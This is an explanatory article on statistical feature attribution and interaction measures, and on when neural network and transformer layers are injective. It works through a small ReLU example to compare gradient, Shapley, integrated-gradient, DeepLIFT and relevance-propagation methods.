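# Statistical feature attribution for complex models: measuring feature effects and interactions when transformations are not invertible

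## What does it mean to measure a feature's effect on a model?

Feature attribution gives each input of a predictive model a number, the attribution, for how much that input contributed to the model's output. A model here is any function f that takes a list of inputs and returns a number, such as a price, a probability of disease, or the score a network gives to the label "dog". A feature is one input, or a group of inputs treated as a unit, such as a word or a column of a table. Developers use attributions to debug models, and doctors, lenders and their customers use them as reasons for a prediction. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, separate local explanations, which concern a single prediction (why did this patient get this diagnosis?), from global ones, which concern the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

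### Where the coefficients are the whole answer

In a linear model, f(x) = β0 + β1x1 + … + βpxp, the contribution of feature j is simply its coefficient times its value. If a price model adds €2,000 for every square metre, area contributes €100,000 to the predicted price of a 50 m² flat. To explain why this flat is cheaper than most, we can compare its area with the average. If the average flat has 60 m², area contributes 2,000 × (50 − 60) = −€20,000 relative to that average. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* gives the general form of this centred contribution as βjxj − βjE[Xj], where E[Xj] is the feature's average in the data, and shows that the centred contributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

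Both figures for the area are correct, but they use different baselines. A baseline is the reference input, or distribution of inputs, against which a contribution is measured. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that attribution always involves a baseline, because blaming an outcome on a cause implicitly compares it with what happens when the cause is absent. For image models, they suggest an all-black image. Attributions satisfy completeness if they sum to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline.

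A feature's measured effect describes only the model. An attribution of €30,000 to a nearby park describes how the model calculates a price, but doesn't establish whether adding a park would raise prices. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attributions can be used to answer that question only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state.

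### What a product or a threshold breaks

Multiplying a feature's coefficient by its value works because βj doesn't depend on xj or on the other features. If the model includes a product of two features, the effect of each depends on the value of the other. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) gives the example w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x1x2. Raising x1 by one unit changes the output by w1 + w3x2, so x1 has no single coefficient to report.

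The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* gives an example with house prices. A small house in a bad location costs 150,000; a good location adds 50,000 and a large size adds 100,000. If a large house in a good location costs 300,000, adding these amounts gives the correct price for all four combinations of size and location. If it costs 400,000, the extra 100,000 is an effect of size and location together.

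Thresholds cause a different problem. For models without fixed coefficients, the natural substitute is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input at the point being explained. Sundararajan and colleagues show how this fails with a one-input function, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) is a common building block of neural networks. As x goes from a baseline of 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the slope at 2 is zero, and multiplying it by x's value gives x an attribution of zero, even though x is the only input that changed.

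The leftover 100,000 in the house example is an interaction, which is usually defined as non-additivity. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) say that a set of features interacts in f if f cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of those features. For two features, this means that f cannot be written as a function of x1 plus a function of x2 when any other features are held fixed. ReLU(x1 + x2) cannot be split this way, so it contains an interaction even though it doesn't multiply x1 by x2. According to *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017), interactions in feedforward networks arise at hidden units with nonlinear activations, and later layers carry them to the output.

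When each feature has only two possible values, four queries are enough to test whether two features interact. A query is one run of the model on a chosen input, with only the output observed. The test measures how much switching x1 on changes the output, first with x2 on and then with x2 off. If the two changes differ, the features interact, and the size of the difference measures how far the function is from additive. For the expensive house, the difference is (400,000 − 200,000) − (250,000 − 150,000) = 100,000.

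Whether two features interact can depend on the scale of the output. The review *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) notes that a nonlinear change of scale can sometimes remove an interaction. Such a change can also create one. For example, a classifier whose raw score is −4 + 2x1 + 2x2 is additive, so the four-query test gives 0. The logistic function converts the scores −4, −2 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, and the test on these probabilities gives 0.28. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu explain the raw class score, while *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) explains the predicted probability. The two could therefore disagree about whether an interaction exists in the same classifier without either being wrong.

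### An example small enough to write out

One example is the function f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + x3/2, whose three independent inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, giving eight possible combinations.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | x1 × x2 | x3/2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
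| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The output is 0 for three inputs, 0.5 for three, 1 for one and 1.5 for one, with an average of 0.5. The fourth and fifth columns agree in every row, so on these inputs the threshold unit computes the product of x1 and x2, which is their logical AND. The unit and the product can differ on other inputs. At x1 = x2 = 0.5, for example, the ReLU gives 0 and the product is 0.25. The example is tiny, but its nonlinear part is a standard component. Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, uses the unit's equivalence to AND to build logic circuits out of network layers, and extends it to k inputs by subtracting k − 1 instead of 1. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, start from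 the same equivalence and ask how few such units a network needs to compute the AND of every pair among many features.

Multiplying each feature's slope by its value gives the wrong total even here. At (1, 1, 1), the slopes are 1, 1 and 0.5, so the attributions sum to 2.5, while the output is 1.5.

A table that covers every combination of the inputs is called a factorial design. Tsang, Enouen and Liu trace the idea to nineteenth-century agricultural trials at Rothamsted. They write that many researchers long preferred to vary one thing at a time, until Ronald Fisher argued in the 1920s that only factorial designs yield information about interactions. The table supports his argument. An experimenter who started from (0, 0, 0) and switched on one input at a time would see no change from x1, no change from x2 and 0.5 from x3, and would wrongly conclude that x1 and x2 do nothing.

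Averaging over the other inputs repairs this, at a price. When x1 is 1 the output averages 0.75, and when x1 is 0 it averages 0.25. The main effect of x1, the part of the output that depends on x1 alone after averaging over the rest, is therefore +0.25 or −0.25 around the overall mean. By symmetry x2 has the same main effect. So does x3, although x3 adds 0.5 in every case, while x1 adds 1 when x2 is on and nothing when x2 is off. (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu use "main effect" more narrowly, for a feature that does not interact at all. In their usage only x3 has one.)

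Oh addresses this ambiguity for single predictions. To measure a feature's in-context effect, Oh compares the model's output on the input being explained with its output when that feature's value is replaced by the value from a randomly drawn background row. To measure the standalone effect, Oh compares the output on the same background row with the output when only this feature's value is taken from the input. The interaction is the difference between the two effects.

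These effects are averaged over all backgrounds. At (1, 1, 1), x1 has a standalone effect of 0.25 and an in-context effect of 0.5, so x2 amplifies the effect of x1. For x3, both effects are 0.25. At (1, 0, 1), the standalone effect of x1 is still 0.25, but its in-context effect is 0 because x2 is 0.

Even the interaction value can be the same for different kinds of interaction. Oh points out that an AND with one input off and an OR with both inputs on give the same value (−0.25 if the inputs are fair coin flips), whereas the other input blocks the feature in the AND and makes it redundant in the OR. To distinguish such cases, Oh gives each feature one of six labels, such as "amplified", "redundant" or "gated". On real tabular data, 45–57% of the feature pairs with nearly identical scores from SHAP, a widely used attribution method, received different labels. This percentage depends partly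 on how small an effect the user chooses to ignore, but it is too large to be explained by a few unusual cases.

### Three questions about the same table

To find which input produced a given output, we read the table from right to left. An output of 1.5 can only have come from (1, 1, 1). An output of 0.5 could have come from any of three rows, so we can infer only that x3 was on and that x1 and x2 were not both on. The function is not injective (it sends different inputs to the same output), so we cannot always recover the row from the output.

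We can measure what each feature did without inverting the model, because we normally know the input and can run the model on other inputs to compare the outputs. For example, the model outputs 0.5 for (1, 0, 1). Switching x1 off changes the input to (0, 0, 1) but leaves the output at 0.5. Switching x3 off instead changes the input to (1, 0, 0) and lowers the output by 0.5, to 0. These comparisons work even when many inputs share an output.

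The measured effects also depend on how the analyst defines the features. If an analyst treats x1 and x2 as one unit u, which is on when both are on, the example becomes u + x3/2, which has no interaction even though the model is the same. Tsang, Enouen and Liu give "not good" as an example from text: the two words interact strongly, and a reader may well prefer a single score for the phrase. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu build on this preference with a method that merges interacting features into groups and scores each group by switching it on alone against the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the input (1, 1, 1) gets 1 for the group {x1, x2} and 0.5 for x3, which sum to the output.

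### Choices every method makes

Methods for complex models fall into two broad families. One passes the output score backward through the layers, dividing it at each step until it reaches the inputs. The other runs the model with features changed or removed and compares the outputs.

For the querying family, Covert and colleagues found that three choices specify a method completely: what behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove a feature, and how to summarise the results. Removal needs a rule because most models refuse an input with a gap in it, so something has to fill the gap. The choices are independent of one another and any combination is possible. Covert and colleagues fitted 26 existing methods into the scheme and made more than 60 new ones by recombining the parts. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, later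 gave the scheme a stricter mathematical form for methods that produce scores. Some well-known cases, following Covert and colleagues:

| Method | What it explains | What replaces a removed feature | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | one prediction | zero | removes one feature at a time |
| LIME, for tables | one prediction | draws from a replacement distribution | fits an additive model to the answers |
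| SHAP | one prediction | draws that either ignore or fit the known features | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | error over a dataset | draws that ignore the known features | removes one feature at a time |
| SAGE | error over a dataset | draws that fit the known features | Shapley value |

The Shapley value averages a feature's added contribution over all the orders in which one could reveal the features.

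How much the choices matter is easy to see at (1, 1, 1). Keep the behaviour fixed as "this prediction" and vary the other two:

| Replacement | Summary | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | Output minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | take the feature away from the full input | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| zero | add the feature to the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| average over 0 and 1 | take the feature away from the full input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
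| average over 0 and 1 | add the feature to the baseline | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Depending on the row, x1 has twice the effect of x3, the same effect, or no effect. All the values are exact, but each row measures a slightly different quantity. None of the rows satisfies completeness, because removing each feature alone counts the interaction twice and adding each alone leaves it out.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) shows why the replacement value matters by comparing a linear function with the same function plus a product term β12x1x2. Against a baseline (b1, b2), the linear function has no interaction. The product term adds an interaction of β12(x1 − b1)(x2 − b2), and it also adds β12b2(x1 − b1) to the effect of x1 alone. The score of x1 therefore depends on b2, the value that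 replaces x2. In the running example, β12 and x1 are both 1, so the extra term is 0 when both baselines are zero and 0.25 when both are one half. These are the two "add" entries for x1 in the table.

Two attribution methods can both satisfy completeness and still divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), where the output rises by 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up slopes along the straight line from baseline to input and assigns the whole increase to x1, which sets the output because it is the smaller value. The Shapley approach assigns half to each feature. Both pairs of scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is somewhat subjective.

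Backward methods have no explicit removal step, but they require similar choices. Several need a baseline, and each needs a rule for dividing a score at every layer. Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

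## What is lost when a transformation cannot be inverted?

A transformation is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. An injective transformation can be inverted on the outputs it can produce, because each comes from exactly one input. The preimage of an output is the set of all inputs that the transformation sends to it. In the running example, f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + x3/2 with inputs of 0 or 1, the preimage of 0.5 contains three inputs and the preimage of 0.7 is empty.

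### How layers merge inputs

The simplest way to merge inputs is a projection, a linear map to fewer dimensions. The sum x1 + x2 sends (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same output, and adding (1, −1) to any input leaves the sum unchanged. Max-pooling, which many image networks use to shrink their layers, keeps only the largest value in a group. It turns (3, 1), (3, 2) and (0, 3) into 3, so the output does not determine the smaller value or the position of the larger one.

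A ReLU maps all inputs of zero or below to 0 and keeps positive inputs distinct. If x1 and x2 can be any real numbers, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 0.5 only on the line x1 + x2 = 1.5, but it outputs 0 on the whole half-plane x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The sum already gives all points on a line like this the same value, and the ReLU then merges all such lines in the half-plane into a single output.

*Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the preimage for a whole layer of such units as the solution of a mixed system. Each unit with a positive output supplies an equation that the input must satisfy, while each unit with output 0 supplies only an inequality. The solution can be a single point, a bounded region or an unbounded one. For example, a layer with one input x and two units, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1), outputs (2,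 0) only when x = 3, but outputs (0, 0) for every x from −1 to 1. Without the second unit, the layer would output 0 for every x ≤ 1.

These regions can include images of different digits. For a network whose first layer has 100 ReLU units, Behrmann and colleagues found altered versions of an image of a 3, one showing a 6 and the other a 4, that give exactly the same first-layer outputs as the original, so every later layer also gives the same outputs for all three. The amount of information a layer loses can also depend on the image. They trained a second network, with a first layer of 3,500 units, on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Test images that activated at least 784 units had a single point as their preimage, which means the layer's outputs determined the image exactly. With fewer than 723 active units the preimage had infinite volume, and in between both finite and infinite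 volumes occurred.

Once a layer has merged two inputs, later layers receive identical values and cannot separate them. But a layer that merges some points may lose no information about the inputs it actually receives. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2021), in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, give the example of a ReLU applied directly to the output of another ReLU, which changes nothing because none of the incoming numbers are negative. Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU layers*, show that a layer can be injective on the bounded region where the data lie even if it is not injective on the whole space.

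### Why a ReLU layer needs twice as many outputs as inputs

Suppose a ReLU layer takes any n real numbers as input and has no biases. Near a given input x, only the active units respond to small changes, and each supplies one linear equation. These equations determine the n inputs only if the active units' weight vectors span n-dimensional space. Puthawala and colleagues prove that the layer is injective exactly when the vectors span the space at every x, counting units at their threshold as active.

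The factor of two comes from comparing x with −x. A unit without a bias that is on at x is off at −x, so the layer needs n units for x and another n for −x. With fewer than 2n outputs, it always gives some different inputs the same output. With exactly 2n, the units must come in pairs whose weights point in opposite directions. For two inputs, the units ReLU(x1), ReLU(−x1), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2) lose no information, since x1 = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) and likewise for x2. Without the second unit, (−1, 0) and (−2, 0) would give the same output. A unit with a negative bias, such as the threshold unit in the running example with its bias of −1, doesn't count towards the total because it is off for every input close to zero.

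Random weights rarely form such pairs, so a layer that uses them needs more outputs to be injective. For independent normally distributed weights and a large number of inputs, Puthawala and colleagues show that the layer is almost certainly injective with at least 10.5 times as many outputs as inputs, and almost certainly not injective with at most 3.3 times as many. Stojnic (2024) reports in *Deep ReLU networks* that later work puts the threshold at about 6.7 times as many.

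A network can be injective without doubling its width at every layer, as long as the network as a whole expands enough. With 100 inputs, doubling at every layer would require 102,400 outputs after ten layers. Puthawala and colleagues instead alternate injective blocks, which widen the data, with random linear maps that shrink them again to as few as 2n + 1 dimensions, and prove that the result is injective with probability 1. The n inputs trace out an n-dimensional surface inside the wider space. Specifying a pair of points on that surface takes 2n numbers, so the directions joining such pairs fill at most 2n dimensions. A projection merges two points only if it flattens the direction between them, and a random projection from a large enough space almost surely flattens none of these directions. For 100 inputs, 201 outputs are enough, however many blocks the network has.

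Stojnic finds a similar saving for networks with random weights in every layer. Total expansions of 6.70, 8.27, 9.49 and 10.12 are enough for one, two, three and four layers, so the fourth layer need only be about 7% wider than the third. If every layer had to expand by the single-layer threshold of 6.70, four layers would need a total expansion of about 2,000.

Many classifiers output fewer dimensions than they take in. If pixel values can vary continuously, a network that turns 784 of them into ten class scores must give some different inputs the same scores, whatever its weights, because no continuous map from 784 dimensions to ten is injective.

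### Why language models keep prompts apart

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The sequence length is also limited, so the number of possible prompts is finite, which makes injectivity much easier to achieve. For example, x1 + 2x2 maps (2, 0) and (0, 1) to the same value if the inputs can be any real numbers, but if each input must be 0 or 1, the four possible pairs give four different values (0, 1, 2 and 3).

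Decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, process text from left to right and compute a vector, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. They predict the next token from the last token's final hidden state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely (with probability 1 over the random draw of the model's initial parameters) lead to different last-token states. The theorem applies to the whole map from prompts to states, and individual components still merge inputs. For example, layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector and rescales the result, so it turns (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) into the same vector.

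The idea already works for a single unit that computes w1x1 + w2x2 from inputs of 0 or 1. Two of its four inputs collide only if w1 = 0, w2 = 0, w1 = w2 or w1 = −w2. These conditions describe four lines in the plane of possible weights. Lines have no area, so randomly drawn weights land on one with probability 0. The proof for transformers follows the same plan:

1. Fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series, because every component of the model is real-analytic and combining such components preserves the property.
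2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, the general counterpart of lines without area. To exclude the first possibility, it is enough to find one choice of parameters that separates the two prompts. If they differ in the last token, the network can simply pass that token's vector through. If they first differ earlier, one attention head (a component that copies information between positions) can carry the differing token to the end.
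3. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the parameters that cause any collision at all still form a set of measure zero. Random initialisation avoids it with probability 1.
4. A step of gradient descent is itself an analytic map on the parameters. It can stretch and bend regions of parameter space but, outside a set of measure zero, cannot flatten them. After any finite number of steps the parameters still have a probability density, and a collision still has probability 0.

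The theorem requires smooth activation functions such as GELU, a positive constant in the denominator of layer normalisation, an initial distribution with a density, and training step sizes between 0 and 1. It does not cover ReLU, because the single unit ReLU(w1x1 + w2x2) outputs 0 for all four inputs when both weights are negative, which happens a quarter of the time if the weights are drawn symmetrically around zero. An engineer can also force a collision by giving two tokens identical vectors.

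To test the result, Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and code through six language models and compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token states. They found no collisions, defined as distances below 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

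### What rounding does

The proof treats parameters and states as real numbers, but computers round them, so the result must fail for some prompts. The last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates and, at 16 bits each, can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a state. The tests show that these collisions are very hard to find with ordinary prompts, which is probably what matters in practice, but they cannot rule collisions out.

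von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, gives a criterion for how much rounding is safe. If every state moves by less than half the smallest distance between any two of them, no two can meet. In November 2025 von Strauss tested this on LLaMA-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion, using up to 100,000 texts. There were no collisions at the models' normal 16-bit precision, or after rounding the stored hidden states to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced some, mostly in the deeper layers, including 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 4-bit grid is 17 times coarser than the 8-bit one, and in the deeper layers its steps were too large to meet the criterion.

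Nikolaou and colleagues also used 4-bit rounding and found no collisions, but they rounded the model's weights, whereas von Strauss rounded its states to a coarse grid. Rounding the weights changes the function the model computes, but the states can still take finely spaced values.

### Recovering the prompt

Injectivity guarantees that only one prompt fits a given state, but finding that prompt is a separate problem. Nikolaou and colleagues solve it for cases where the hidden states at all positions of a layer are available. The first state depends only on the first token, so their algorithm, SIPIT, tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then fixes that token and searches for the next in the same way. The number of trials is at most the prompt length times the vocabulary size, and usually far smaller because SIPIT uses gradients to choose promising candidates. On 100 prompts of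 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, while trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. Finding an efficient method that uses only the last token's state remains an open problem.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, use a different search for the same task. They optimise a continuous vector for each position and choose a token only at the end. On 10-token prompts, their method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. When they doubled the number of optimisation steps and checked up to 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000, the figure rose to 97.5%. SIPIT reached 100% on prompts of the same kind, so the errors came from the search and not from ambiguity in the states.

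The model's output, like its hidden states, may identify the prompt. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a small change to the proof that extends injectivity from hidden states to the full next-token distribution, under the same assumptions.

### Why recovering an input does not explain its effect

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that injectivity gives interpretability research a sound foundation. Injectivity does mean that information about the prompt is almost surely present in a last-token state even when a method fails to find it, but it doesn't explain how the model uses that information.

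A small change to the running example shows that the two questions are separate. Adding 0.01x1 + 0.02x2 to f gives all eight inputs different outputs, so the new function is injective. An output of 0.51, for instance, can now only come from (1, 0, 1). But the effects hardly change. The main effect of x1 rises from ±0.25 to ±0.255, and the interaction between x1 and x2 is still 1. We also can't work out how much x1 contributed to the 0.51 just by recovering the input (1, 0, 1). We need to know that the output would have been 0.5 with x1 off.

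In large networks, confusing the two questions can produce explanations of things the model does not do. Researchers sometimes test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm by matching parts of its internal state to the algorithm's variables. They swap one such part for its value on another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if hidden states are injective and the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under mild further conditions. In the paper's experiments, even language models with random, untrained weights passed the test perfectly on a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The state still contains the whole prompt, so a flexible enough matching can compute the answer itself. Restricting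 the matching to linear maps avoids this, but it assumes that networks store information linearly.

Experiments in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) suggest that we have to change a state to find out which parts of it matter. Bell identified the 128 directions in a middle-layer state that locally had the most effect on the prediction loss. Removing them from Mistral-7B barely changed its next-token probabilities (by 0.06 nats, a unit for the difference between distributions), while keeping only them changed the probabilities by several nats. GPT-2 models showed the reverse pattern. For the larger models, Bell estimated the directions from only 200 examples, and they varied with the sample, so the exact split is unreliable. Still, we could not have predicted either result from knowing that a state determines the prompt.

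### When non-invertibility matters for attribution

As the running example showed, we can measure effects by querying the model, without inverting it. This works even when the model maps the inputs being compared to the same values. For the network that gives a 3, a 6 and a 4 the same first-layer outputs, replacing one of these images with another has a measured effect of zero, which is correct because the change makes no difference to this model. Averages over many such comparisons, including Shapley values, also require only running the model forward.

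Merging matters for methods that carry scores backward from the output. For instance, when max-pooling turns (3, 2) into 3, the result does not determine how to divide its score between the two inputs.

Non-invertibility also matters when we want the effect of a feature that the model does not take as input. In the running example, suppose the sum s = x1 + x2 rises from 0 to 1. The model accepts only x1 and x2, so we have to choose between the two inputs with s = 1. In the original function, both inputs leave the output unchanged, but in the injective version, one raises it by 0.01 and the other by 0.02, so the effect of s depends on how we choose between them. No input has s = 3, so we cannot evaluate the model at that value.

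Empty preimages also occur in language models. In activation steering, researchers add a vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse fewer requests. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, extend the injectivity proof to show that the altered states almost surely correspond to no prompt. They conclude that steering a model into a behaviour is not evidence that a user could produce that behaviour with a prompt. Their proof rules out only an exact match, so a prompt might still produce similar behaviour through different states. But when they searched for prompts that reproduce the steered states of three widely used models, their best candidates were far from a match.

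## Can each input be traced back through the layers?

The output of max-pooling doesn't show which position the largest value came from, but a computer that has just run the network still has all the values in memory and can send the score back to the right position. All backward methods run the model on the input being explained and store the intermediate values, so they never need to invert a layer. They are also fast. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that one backward pass can score every pixel of an image, whereas measuring the effect of removing each feature takes a separate run per feature.

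The stored values don't determine how to divide the score, and the methods differ mainly in their rules for doing this.

### Gradients

The gradient uses the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the slopes along each path from an input to the output and adds up the paths. In the running example, let s = x1 + x2 − 1 and u = ReLU(s), so that f = u + x3/2. Then

∂f/∂x1 = ∂f/∂u × ∂u/∂s × ∂s/∂x1 = 1 × ∂u/∂s × 1,

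where ∂u/∂s is 1 if s is positive and 0 if s is negative. At (0, 0, 1), s is −1 and the ReLU is off, so x1 and x2 both get a slope of zero, while x3 gets 0.5. The zeros are correct for small changes, but switching on both x1 and x2 raises the output from 0.5 to 1.5.

At (1, 1, 1), the slopes for x1, x2 and x3 are 1, 1 and 0.5. Switching x1 off lowers the output by 1, which matches its slope. Switching off both x1 and x2 also lowers the output by 1, although their slopes add up to 2, because the ReLU has already reached zero after the first switch. Four of the eight inputs, such as (1, 0, 1), lie exactly at the ReLU's threshold, where its slope isn't defined and most software uses 0.

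For a deep ReLU network, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the gradient as a product of matrices:

∂f/∂x = W1ᵀM1 × W2ᵀM2 × … × WnᵀMn × v.

Wl contains the weights of layer l, the diagonal matrix Ml has a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one, and v selects the class to explain. As long as the same units stay active, the network is a linear function plus a constant that comes from the biases. Multiplying slopes by inputs at (1, 1, 1) gave 2.5 instead of the output of 1.5 because it left out the threshold unit's bias of −1, which belongs to no input.

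### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline b to the input x, then multiplies by how much the feature changed:

IGi = (xi − bi) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi(b + t(x − b)) dt.

On the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), all three inputs equal t, and the ReLU switches on when 2t exceeds 1. The slopes for x1 and x2 are therefore both 0 on the first half of the line and 1 on the second, which averages to 1/2. The slope for x3 is 1/2 throughout. Each feature scores 1/2, and the three scores sum to 1.5, the full rise in the output.

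Completeness holds for any baseline, but each input's share can change with the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0, 0), x1 doesn't change and gets 0, while x2 gets 1 and x3 gets 0.5. Software has to approximate the integral by computing slopes at many points, so the amount of computation grows with the number of steps.

DeepLIFT avoids most of this computation by propagating differences instead of slopes. It runs the model on the input and on a reference input, and under its "rescale" rule each ReLU passes back the ratio of its change in output to its change in input. Between (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), s rises from −1 to 1 and u from 0 to 1. The ratio is 1/2, so x1 and x2 get 1/2 each, as with integrated gradients.

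The two methods can disagree in deeper networks, because DeepLIFT's ratios depend on how the network arranges its calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues gave an example with two formulas for the same function:

- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Both formulas output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The rescale rule gives x1 and x2 scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first formula, but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, since it uses only the slopes of the overall function. Implementation invariance is the property that networks computing the same function get the same attributions.

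### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output itself and, in its basic form, needs no baseline. Suppose unit j has received a relevance score Rj, and input i contributed zij to that unit, where zij is the input's activation times its weight. The rule is

Ri = Σj (zij / Σk zkj) × Rj.

Each unit distributes its relevance in shares that sum to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Because of this conservation rule, the final scores sum to the output.

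Many rules conserve relevance. A common variant, the αβ rule, divides a unit's relevance separately among its positive and negative contributions and weights the two groups by α and −β, with α − β = 1. If a unit with a relevance of 2 receives contributions of 3 and −1, the rule assigns 2α to the first input and −2β to the second, which add up to 2. The z+ rule is the case α = 1, β = 0, which ignores negative contributions.

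| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing −1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| αβ rule with α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| z+ rule | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4.99 sum to 0.01, so their shares are 500 and −499. Implementations often add a small number ε to the denominator to limit this, but relevance is then no longer exactly conserved. With ε = 0.01, the shares become 250 and −249.5, which sum to 0.5 instead of 1, so half the relevance is lost.

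The scores also depend on how biases are treated. At (1, 1, 1), the threshold unit in the running example has a relevance of 1 and receives 1 from x1, 1 from x2 and −1 from its bias. If the bias counts as a contribution, x1 and x2 get 1 each and the bias gets −1. The scores of the three inputs then match gradient times input. If only x1 and x2 share the relevance, they get 1/2 each. The z+ rule also gives them 1/2 each, because it drops the negative bias.

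### Why some rules ignore the later layers

The z+ rule produces clean-looking heatmaps of images, and several other methods use it, including Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop. Sixt and colleagues show that in a deep network these heatmaps hardly depend on which class they are meant to explain. The argument has four steps:

1. At each layer, the z+ rule multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix of shares. None of the shares is negative, so the whole backward pass is a product of non-negative matrices.
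2. The columns of a non-negative matrix are arrows at most 90° apart. Multiplying by the next layer's matrix replaces them with non-negative mixtures of themselves, which lie between the old arrows. The fan of arrows therefore narrows as the product grows.
3. In the limit, all the columns point in one direction c, and the product has rank one, meaning that it can be written as cγᵀ. Applied to any vector v, it gives c(γᵀv), which is always a multiple of c.
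4. The last layers, which separate the classes, affect only v. They can scale the heatmap or flip its sign but can't change its pattern, and software usually removes the scale before displaying it.

For example, suppose every layer has the share matrix with columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), and v is (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for another. After one layer, the two heatmaps are these columns, which differ clearly. After five layers, the heatmaps are about (0.67, 0.33) and (0.66, 0.34).

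The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. Fully connected layers meet this condition. Convolutional layers mix only nearby positions, so convergence across the whole image is slower. With 1×1 filters, convergence happens only within each position.

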